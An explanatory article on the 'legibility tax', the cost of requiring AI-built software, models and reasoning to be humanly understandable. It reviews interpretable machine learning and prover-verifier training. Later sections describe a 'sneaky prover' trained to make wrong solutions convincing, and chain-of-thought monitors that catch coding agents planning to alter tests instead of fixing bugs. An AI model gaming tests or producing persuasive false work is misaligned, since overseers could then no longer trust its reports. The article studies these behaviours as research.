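# The legibility tax on AI-driven engineering and research

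## What is the legibility tax?

The legibility tax is the performance, money or time that people give up when they require AI systems to produce work that humans can understand. The work may be code, a prediction model, an engineering design, a mathematical proof or a research result. The term first appeared in the technical literature on language models in 2024. It adapts an older idea, the "alignment tax", which is what people give up to make an AI system do what they intend.

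For example, a company might ask its AI system for a program that sorts a long list of records, and be offered two. The first is a few dense lines that use a bitonic sorter, which compares and swaps elements in a fixed pattern so that many processors can work at once. It is fast, but nobody at the company can follow it well enough to say whether it contains a mistake. The second is slower, but any of the company's engineers can read it from top to bottom. If the company chooses the second, the speed it gives up is the legibility tax. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with bitonic sorting code, as an example of what a very capable AI might one day write, but does not measure the speed of either kind of program.

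Legibility is the degree to which a competent person, in a stated time, can follow a system or result well enough to find its errors. Kirchner and colleagues compare it to a court's written opinion, which lets outsiders examine the reasons for a decision.

Legibility does not guarantee correctness, and an unreadable program can be free of bugs. When a clear program contains a bug, its clarity lets a reader find the bug. Legibility also differs from an explanation supplied afterwards. Such an explanation describes how a model arrived at its output, whether the reasoning was right or wrong, and Kirchner and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily complex. A reader can judge a legible output without knowing what went on inside the model.

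Checkability is the concept closest to legibility. An output is checkable if some verifier, usually a weaker one, accepts correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones, even those that an adversary has written to fool it (soundness). The verifier can be a small language model or a proof-checking program, so checkability does not require a human reader. A computer can confirm every line of a proof too long for any mathematician to read. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate checkability from correctness, which the 2024 definition had included in completeness, so a model may get some problems wrong and still give sound, checkable proofs on the others. They report a method that avoids the legibility tax, but they tested it with a small model as the verifier and ran no experiment on human readers, which leaves open whether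 the tax can be avoided when people must understand the output.

### Gross and net tax

Let D be the set of all designs that could do a job, L the subset that a stated reader can follow, and P(d) the performance of a design d, in a unit such as dollars a year. The gross tax is

G = (highest P(d) in D) − (highest P(d) in L).

Every design in L also belongs to D, so G can never be negative. It is zero whenever one of the best designs is legible. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), an analysis of trade-offs in machine learning, states the same condition for prediction models, where accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues proposed a way to quantify the loss. They built models in a sequence of interpretable steps, derived measures of interpretability from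 those steps, and called the accuracy given up the "price".

An experiment's result can differ from G, because nobody searches the whole of D. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) make this tractable by leaving interpretability undefined. They take some subset of models as interpretable, and model enforcement as requiring the learning algorithm to pick the best-fitting model from that subset. Whether a trade-off then appears depends on whether the restriction adds statistical risk, that is, expected error on new cases. With little data, searching a smaller class gives fewer chances to fit noise, and can return a better model than searching all the models. A legible model can therefore beat an opaque one in an experiment even though G, which compares the best of each kind, is never below zero.

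The net tax subtracts what legibility saves later:

N = G − S,

where S is the difference between the two designs in the cost of debugging, maintenance and failures. Unlike G, N can be negative. Suppose the two sorting programs are the best of their kinds and have the following yearly figures, all invented for illustration.

| | Fast program | Readable program |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work, after running costs | $100,000 | $90,000 |
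| Repairs and changes, at $100 an hour | $30,000 (300 hours) | $12,000 (120 hours) |
| Expected loss from a $200,000 failure | $10,000 (5% chance) | $2,000 (1% chance) |
| Remainder | $60,000 | $76,000 |

The gross tax is $10,000. The readable program saves $18,000 in engineers' time and $8,000 in expected failure costs, so S is $26,000. The net tax is minus $16,000, which means the company earns more with the readable program even though it is slower.

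However, the sign of the net tax depends on scale. If the company sorts ten times as many records while repair and failure costs stay the same, the speed advantage grows to $100,000 and the net tax becomes plus $74,000. The two programs break even at 2.6 times the original workload. A faster program saves money every time it runs, whereas much of the saving from legibility comes when somebody has to change or repair the code. Code that runs constantly and seldom changes is therefore most likely to have a positive net tax.

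### From alignment tax to legibility tax

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that aligning such a system would add significant development time. The blog essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits him with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term "alignment tax". In a 2020 talk, summarised in the reference entry *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished between getting people to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it by advancing methods that are easier to align.

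The "tax" includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money, according to markovial and Dakara in another reference entry on the term. They add that with no tax there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with a maximal tax an aligned system is useless. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) had already made a similar division for competition between AI projects. A safe system can lose to a rival on performance, cost or the date it becomes available, and which matters most depends on the contest.

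*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) measured the tax by giving language models a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour and then testing them on Python coding. The smaller models paid a tax, doing markedly worse with the prompt, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) described the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as a low-tax technique. It said the size of the tax matters because developers may not adopt a technique with a high one.

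In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the cost of alignment into three taxes. A performance tax is a drop in what the aligned model can do compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time that alignment adds before the model is ready for use.

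Leike also proposed a common way to measure the performance tax, by how much extra computing the aligned model needs during use to recover the lost performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In his other example, the model produces four answers on 10% of tasks. He puts that tax at 40%, but three extra answers on 10% of tasks add 30% more computing.

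Leike's post dealt with alignment in general. Two years later he co-wrote the prover-verifier paper, which cites the post and applies the idea to the readability of a language model's answers, calling it the "legibility tax". The new term is narrower. It concerns whether people can follow a system's work, which may be hard even when the system is well aligned and easy even when it pursues a bad goal.

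### The three taxes applied to legibility

The 2024 experiment showed the performance tax. OpenAI's researchers trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model could check, and it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. Leike's measure also applies to the sorting programs. If the readable program needs 15% more machine time to sort the same list, the performance tax is 15%.

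Decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, provide an example of a development tax. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares ordinary trees with those from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for trees with very few branches. The GOSDT trees were much sparser and easier to read, but took up to a hundred times as much computing time to find. Only the builder needs this extra computing time, and someone who later uses the finished tree only has to answer a few questions.

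Human review can impose a time-to-deployment tax. Software teams usually propose changes through pull requests, which colleagues can inspect before the code joins the shared codebase. If a person must understand each pull request, finished code has to wait for a reader. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team at the company that removed this requirement. People may review pull requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but do not have to, and other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

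Delays of this kind can shrink with practice. Leike reports that the alignment work for GPT-3 took about nine months, and that by late 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. He did not expect this improvement to continue indefinitely, because more capable models would take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and those would need new methods.

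### Legible to whom?

A figure for the tax means little without a specified reader, because the set L in the definition contains the designs that a particular person can follow, to a particular depth, in a particular time. The performance tax can look enormous if that standard is strict and vanish if it is lax. A specialist in parallel algorithms might work through the bitonic program in an afternoon, while a new recruit might need a month. Allowing more time or expertise can only add designs to L, so it lowers the gross tax or leaves it unchanged. But the longer reading and the specialist's salary add to the development and time-to-deployment taxes.

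Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving paid contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was valid. They acknowledge that this is only one of many ways to measure it. The test is a reasonable proxy for a hurried user, but it is much less informative about an engineer who has a week to approve a change to a payment system.

Legibility also varies in depth. The same paper notes that legibility of code can mean that a reader can trace its execution, find its bugs or summarise its purpose, and a reader who can summarise the code may still miss its bugs. A language model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, raises a further difficulty because every sentence may be clear while a necessary step is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (whether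 a person can read and follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). It distinguishes both from faithfulness (whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used).

How deeply someone needs to understand a system depends on their purpose. *Disciplining Deliberation* observes that people seldom want interpretability for its own sake. An accident investigator needs to trace a single failure, and a maintenance engineer needs to know what a change will break. Neither needs to understand the whole system, and a design that serves one may be useless to the other.

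### The main positions

Some argue that the tax is mostly a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) denies that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, which implies that G is often close to zero. Others accept that the gross tax is real but argue that the savings exceed it, because people can repair and adapt what they understand with less effort, so N is negative. A more pessimistic view is that the tax is real and growing, because the best designs from more capable AI systems will be increasingly far beyond what a person can follow. The most radical position is that human understanding is no longer needed, because AI systems can check one another's work and deliver the savings in S without a human reader.

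OpenAI's software team comes close to the last of these in practice. Its agents wrote a product of more than a million lines in five months, with no code typed by hand. A commentary on the project on the software author Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, is more moderate. It argues that a good harness (the guides and automatic checks that surround a coding agent) should direct human input to where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it.

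Some of these positions are compatible, because they may hold at different times. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* draws a comparison with cars. Making early cars less dangerous was part of making them useful, and only later did further safety features start to make the ride worse. Legibility could follow the same pattern, with benefits that outweigh its drawbacks as long as AI-written programs resemble those that people write.

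## Do interpretable prediction models lose accuracy?

Statisticians argued about the legibility tax on prediction models long before it had that name. A prediction model estimates an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, from a table of facts about each case. An interpretable model uses a calculation that a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. A black box is a model whose calculation is too complex or too secret for people to follow. The gross tax here is any accuracy lost by using an interpretable model instead of a black box.

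### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simplicity and accuracy conflict in prediction, which he called the Occam dilemma. He had helped create CART, a 1984 algorithm for building decision trees, and later invented the random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes him giving single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Random forests predicted better, but were too complex for a doctor to follow, since even fifty trees are too many to follow at once.

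Breiman's paper also reported that one dataset often supports many different models with about the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He saw it as a warning that two statisticians could fit equally good models and draw opposite conclusions about nature. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, now uses the effect to argue against his dilemma. She infers that if many models are equally good, some of them are probably simple.

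Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he compared the wrong models. His simple models were linear ones, which are too rigid for many problems, and CART trees. CART picks one split at a time and never checks whether the finished tree is the best available, so its B grade applies only to that algorithm, not to decision trees in general. Rudin considers a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. In such a model, the predicted risk of rearrest can fall with age and then level off, which a linear model cannot represent.

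Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed with Breiman in a published comment on his paper. He reported that an elaborate scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and that models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. One company's experience is not enough to show who is right, so Rudin's group has tried to prove when the conflict between accuracy and interpretability should disappear.

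### The Rashomon set

Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. For a chosen tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ (lowest L in F) + ε }.

With ε = 0.01, the set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F in the set.

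If the set contains an interpretable model, the gross tax on those data is at most ε, so the question about accuracy becomes whether the set contains such a model. What counts as "equally accurate" depends on the tolerance. A lender, for example, may accept losing a tenth of a point of accuracy but refuse to lose five points.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved several results about when a large Rashomon set contains a simple model. One result assumes that the simple class is drawn at random from a complex class. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a simple class of 526 models gives a 99% probability that the best simple model performs close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the simple class needs 5,156 models. The paper acknowledges that this set-up is artificial. Short rule lists are not chosen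 at random, and all of them might lie in a part of the complex class where the models are poor.

Another theorem in the paper relies on closeness instead of chance. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a small distance of it, and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its error. Under those assumptions, each separate region of the Rashomon set contains a simple model, so a larger set contains more of them. The result depends heavily on the closeness assumption, which already supposes that simple models can imitate good complex ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend this assumption by pointing out that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones and that any boosted ensemble (a series of trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it) is equivalent to a single, deeper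 tree. But the equivalent tree may be far too deep for anyone to read.

In the 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues also tested the idea on 38 public datasets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 seven-level trees at a time, with a tolerance of five percentage points, and compared five standard algorithms on the same data. Where the ratio was large, all five performed within about five points of one another, and the simplest two, logistic regression and CART, continued to perform well on new data. The researchers offer these correlations as evidence for the theory, not proof. Even a "large" ratio was only around 10⁻³⁷ percent, so finding a good tree by random sampling would take something like 10⁴⁰ tries. The case for simple models therefore has to rest on how closely the five algorithms performed, and a gap of five points would matter a great deal to a bank.

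The experiments suggest an easy test. An analyst can run several standard methods on a dataset, and if they all score about the same, searching for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort.

### From noisy data to simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the large Rashomon sets of many datasets to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot explain. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on whether he finds a job, and no database can record that on the day of his release. Their argument has four steps, some of which they prove and others they support with experiments.

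The argument starts with a theorem that noise in the outcomes increases the variance of a model's loss, which here is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A model that is wrong on 10% of cases has a loss variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If noise flips each recorded outcome with 20% probability, the model will be wrong on 26% of cases and the variance rises to 0.19. The theorem holds for any random flip rate below one half, and the paper proves similar results for noise that differs between groups.

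Next, higher variance should make models do worse on new data than on the data used to train them. The supporting theorem puts a ceiling on this gap. With probability at least 1 − p, every good model satisfies

gap ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/p) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/p)),

where n is the number of cases, |R| the number of models that are truly near-optimal, and σ² the largest variance of the loss among them. More noise raises σ² and with it the ceiling. A higher ceiling does not force the gap itself to grow, so this step also needs evidence, and in tests on four datasets the gap did widen as the researchers added noise.

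In the third step, an analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and switch to a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues simulated this process, increasing the noise led to shallower CART trees and smaller boosted ensembles.

Finally, simpler classes have higher Rashomon ratios. The authors prove this for decision trees with yes-or-no inputs, assuming that each final branch of every good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some inputs are too uninformative to produce a good tree alone. Their calculations on 19 datasets agree. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, they prove directly that noise in the inputs raises the ratio. However, a higher ratio does not mean that there are more good models, because the ratio can rise simply when a simpler class has fewer bad ones.

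The conclusion that an even simpler and equally accurate model exists again depends on the closeness assumption of 2019. The 2023 paper describes the link between noise and large Rashomon sets as "mostly supported by experiments". In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin makes the stronger claim that her group's results hold "under very general conditions" when data are noisy. She adds that her students are still working on proofs for different kinds of noise.

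The weaker version of the claim is persuasive even without the theorems. If chance decides many of the outcomes, no model can predict them all, and much of the extra detail in a complex model will describe chance patterns in the training data. Removing that detail does not reduce accuracy. The argument does not show how large any remaining legibility tax is, so that has to be measured.

### Credit scores and rearrests

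In 2018 FICO supplied data on past borrowers for a public competition. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default, and then explain it, because they assumed no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin's team submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won a prize for it. The table gives the accuracy figures that Rudin and colleagues later published for models of the same data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5.

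| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | Interpretable | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | Simple linear | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | Black box | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Sparse additive model | Interpretable | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Boosted trees | Black box | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | Black box | 72.2% | 0.792 |
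| Single tree with seven leaves | Interpretable | about 72% | not given |
| Random forest | Black box | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The best interpretable model beat the best black box by 1.1 points. Most of these figures vary by about two points between test samples, so the results are best read as showing no loss of accuracy from interpretability. Even logistic regression, which is simple in Breiman's narrow sense, scored higher than the boosted trees and the neural network.

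The result may not hold for ordinary applicants, because the borrowers appear to be an unusually risky group, split evenly between those who defaulted and those who repaid. The comparison also comes from the research group that designed the winning model, and researchers with a stake in the black boxes might have put more effort into tuning them.

The same data also show a limit to what a reader can learn from an interpretable model. When the researchers scrambled one variable, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the two-layer additive model's by only 1%, so models with nearly the same accuracy were using different information. A reader can therefore understand how the additive model reaches a score and still be wrong about why people default. Understanding the score may be enough for a lender, which in the United States must by law give reasons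 for refusing credit.

Rudin's other well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS derived from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

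- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives in Broward County, Florida, but she doesn't state a margin, so the comparison doesn't give a figure for the legibility tax.

COMPAS is also a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and *Stop Explaining* says its documentation suggests people could follow the calculation if the owner published it. COMPAS is a black box because the owner keeps that calculation secret. The comparison is therefore good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. Better evidence about complexity comes from research Rudin cites, in which standard and interpretable machine learning predict rearrest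 about equally well across many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

### Do readable models help people find mistakes?

Rudin argues that simple models have a practical advantage even if they are no more accurate in a laboratory, because fewer inputs leave less room for data-entry mistakes. She reports that such mistakes in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms that record only the three inputs of the CORELS list (age, sex and prior offences).

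That comparison somewhat overstates the short list's advantage, because an error in one of 130 factors may barely change the score, whereas a wrong age can reverse the list's prediction. But a defendant or lawyer can check three facts in a minute and see whether correcting one of them would change the result. People can also see what a readable model omits. COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

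Rudin's evidence that legibility can improve accuracy comes from her work, starting in 2007, on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York's power grid. The records included repair notes typed by dispatchers and cable data from the 1880s. *Stop Explaining* reports that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same dataset. But the power company's engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments led the team to correct the data and redefine the problem, after which the predictions improved significantly. Rudin concludes that in such cases the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is reversed.

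The engineers' contribution counts toward S, the savings from legibility. It does not show that G, the gross tax, was negative, because the team could also have trained a black box on the corrected data. A company could in principle use a readable model to clean its data and then deploy an opaque one, but it would lose the engineers' help with the next fault.

The New York story is also an anecdote, because the project had no control group. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a keynote lecture by Rudin, repeats it as the experience that formed her view. A proper experiment would give two groups of engineers the same faulty predictions, show only one group how the model works, and count the mistakes each group catches. It would also have to count the mistakes people miss because a tidy set of rules looks sensible. A model that meets every formal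 standard of sparsity can still fail such a test, and then it would not be legible as defined here.

### Where the trade-off returns

Much of Rudin's case concerns tabular data with meaningful columns and uncertain outcomes. Images and text differ in both respects. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so a rule about a few pixels explains nothing. The correct answer is also seldom random, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that highly complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, and says her theory explains why they have helped so little with noisy problems.

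Low noise does not always produce a trade-off. In MNIST, a standard image-recognition test using handwritten digits, the categories are so distinct that almost any method works. A trade-off can arise when a complicated rule produces the outcomes without any randomness, because the Rashomon set can then be extremely small, according to Rudin and colleagues. They add that the same difficulty arises when someone tries to imitate a black box with a simpler model, because the black box's outputs also follow a complicated, noiseless rule.

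For images, Rudin proposes building some legibility into the network. Her group has trained networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. She describes their accuracy as about equal to that of the networks they were based on. In mammography, her team found that a black box for predicting breast cancer relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model around that signal, and according to INFORMS it did "nearly as well". That implies a small loss of accuracy, but the simpler model gives doctors a warning sign they can look for themselves. These image models are less legible than a scorecard, because a person can see which parts of the image mattered but can't follow every calculation.

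The evidence on tabular data is more contested. Boosted trees have long been among the strongest methods on public benchmarks, and in 2025 and 2026 they were joined near the top by tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables. Rudin and colleagues, writing before most of these systems appeared, observed that researchers had to assemble special collections of "hard" datasets because algorithms so rarely perform differently on ordinary ones. If so, a lead on a hard collection overstates how much accuracy interpretable models lose on a typical table. The lead can still be real and matter in practice. A bank that makes a million lending decisions a year would get 5,000 more right with a model that is half a percentage point more accurate, but the bank cannot tell from an average over many datasets whether its own data are of the hard kind.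 If Rudin's theory is right, the newer models should gain most where outcomes are nearly certain and least where they are noisy. Such benchmarks could test this, but a fair test would include recent interpretable methods and not only CART.

Interpretable models can also be expensive to find. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The analyst sets λ in advance to control how much accuracy to trade for legibility. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm will accept a loss of up to one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one rule. Problems of this kind are computationally hard, and checking every possible list could take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS avoids this by proving that it can skip most of the lists, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute. On the FICO data,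 an optimised seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds and the sparse additive model took 3.15 seconds. These times are trivial for a bank, though ordinary tree-building methods are much faster.

For some types of model, researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set, so that users can choose among all the good models. *VAR* (2025) notes that complete lists exist for decision trees and additive models, but only partial samples are possible for rule lists and neural networks. Skilled labour may cost more than computing. *Stop Explaining* acknowledges that many organisations have nobody trained to build interpretable models, but argues that for serious decisions the extra work still costs less than a flawed model would.

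Rudin does not make this claim about language models. In the AIhub interview, she says that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them, although some researchers are training small ones with weights people can read.

### Does the result apply to AI-built software?

This evidence applies directly to software that contains a prediction model. A coding agent building a loan-approval system can fit a sparse additive model in a few seconds, and the FICO results suggest that the bank would lose little or no accuracy by requiring one.

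These arguments do not generally extend to the rest of the software. Programs do have something like a Rashomon set, consisting of all those that pass the tests and run within, say, 5% of the speed of the fastest. For a web form or a monthly report, the set is presumably enormous and full of readable programs. But the noise argument is no reason to expect this in general. Chance limits how accurate any credit score can be, which keeps black boxes from outperforming interpretable models. A sorting program, however, has one correct output for every input, and engineers can measure even a small gain in speed. The closeness theorem does not apply either, because it requires small changes in a model to have small effects, and changing one character can stop a program from working.

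Rudin and colleagues' point about imitation does carry over to code, as a warning about when to ask for legibility. A readable version of an existing opaque program must reproduce everything the program does, including quirks that other systems may rely on. If an engineer asks for readable code from the outset, any program that meets the specification will do. Legibility is therefore likely to be easier to achieve when it is an initial requirement than when it is added later.

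Rudin also accepts black boxes where a person can verify or correct the output afterwards. For example, a radiologist can compare a model's outline of an organ with the medical scan and redraw the outline. A program is harder to check this way, because a few correct results are little evidence of how it will handle untried inputs.

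## What do language models lose when people must be able to follow them?

Nobody can read a large language model the way a loan officer reads a scorecard, because the model calculates with billions of unlabelled numbers, called weights. People can still ask for legibility in the solution a model produces, in the chain of thought it writes first, or in the weights. The measured penalty ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing.

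### The prover-verifier game

The term "legibility tax" comes from an experiment on grade-school math problems, such as working out a father's age from his daughter's. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

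The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the model's training progressed, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

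To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns them for incorrect solutions that do so. Training proceeds in rounds:

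1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in both roles, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the mixture, and begin again with fresh copies of both models.

The aim is a pair of models that meets the two conditions of checkability, which are completeness and soundness. Kirchner and colleagues proved that these properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

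As the game went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a mistake that the verifier would miss. Its early solutions contained obvious nonsense, but a later one might contain only a single wrong step. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those the model wrote before any of this training.

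Kim and Lee report that the helpful prover, which was trained to be legible, solved only about 60% of the problems, while the model trained for correctness alone solved about 80%. OpenAI describes the same result as the helpful prover keeping half of the improvement that training for correctness alone produced.

A rough calculation shows how those 20 points affect someone who checks every answer. Suppose readers misjudge 15% of the legible model's solutions and 30% of the more accurate model's. These rates are invented, but their ratio roughly matches OpenAI's. Out of 100 problems, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong and the legible model gets 40 wrong, but readers accept 6 wrong solutions from each. They also accept 56 correct solutions from the more accurate model and only 51 from the legible one. The net tax is positive because the legible model's extra mistakes cancel out the readers'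 better judgement. If the legible model solved 70 problems instead of 60, readers would accept more correct solutions (about 60) and fewer wrong ones (4 or 5) than with the more accurate model.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the contractors judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They also did not see the problems for which the model's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round.

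### Where the lost accuracy may come from

The reward formula may explain part of the loss. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem, and V′ is the verifier's score for one of them minus the average for the group. The helpful prover's reward is

- V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution is correct,
- −V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution is wrong,
- −1 if V′ ≤ 0.

The helpful prover therefore loses a full point for a correct solution that scores below average, and half a point for a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average. Kirchner and colleagues prioritised being convincing over being correct because a formula with the opposite priority trained less well. They suspect that under the other formula the two provers developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes.

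The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing as the prover's. When it had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense, which is a warning for any plan in which people check systems far more capable than themselves. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers think a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed both failures.

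Within the workable range, a stronger verifier was harder to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but some still succeeded in round four against verifiers with a thousandth as much.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that their estimate of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic". Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the reader, and a style that helps with one may hinder the other. They suggest training one model for accuracy and a second to turn the first model's working into a proof that people can follow.

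### A separate translator

In 2026, Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's final answer and for making correct answers convincing to a small verifier. A "sneaky" translator received the correct answer in advance and argued for a wrong one.

The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly, and the translator's versions were correct on 56.9%, a legibility tax of 0.1 percentage points. Kim and Lee also trained a single prover in their own version of the 2024 game. It scored only 22.3%, a tax of almost 35 points compared with the solver.

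The design almost guarantees the accuracy result, since a translator can preserve accuracy by copying the solver's answer, and it did so 99.8% of the time. There is little evidence on whether the rewritten solutions help a reader catch mistakes, which is what needs testing. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round of training than in the first, and Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they ran no test with people. Their models were also small and fairly old. The solver and translator had 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion. When they tried a verifier with half a billion, they saw little improvement in legibility.

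Kim and Lee suggest that another main cause of the single prover's low score may have been that it had to write its proof immediately, without a chain of thought. If so, an ordinary prover with some private space to think might recover much of the accuracy without a translator. An experiment that gave both systems the same space would test this.

Translation also shifts some of the tax from accuracy to computing. If a translation is as long as the original solution and comes from a model of the same size, the system uses roughly twice as much computation for each answer. By Leike's measure, that would be a tax of about 100%, even though the accuracy score has barely changed. The extra computation might be trivial for a structural calculation that engineers will rely on for decades, but it would be noticeable for a company that answers millions of routine questions a day.

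Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, and it can do so by a completely different argument. That is enough to check a mathematical result, since a valid proof is valid wherever it came from, but someone who wants to know why an AI agent deleted a file needs the real reason, which a justification written afterwards may leave out.

### The monitorability tax

To monitor a model for misbehavior, people need its original chain of thought. A developer can have a weaker model read a stronger model's reasoning and flag cheating, such as when a coding agent plans to alter a test instead of fixing the bug. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes such monitors as effective at detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking.

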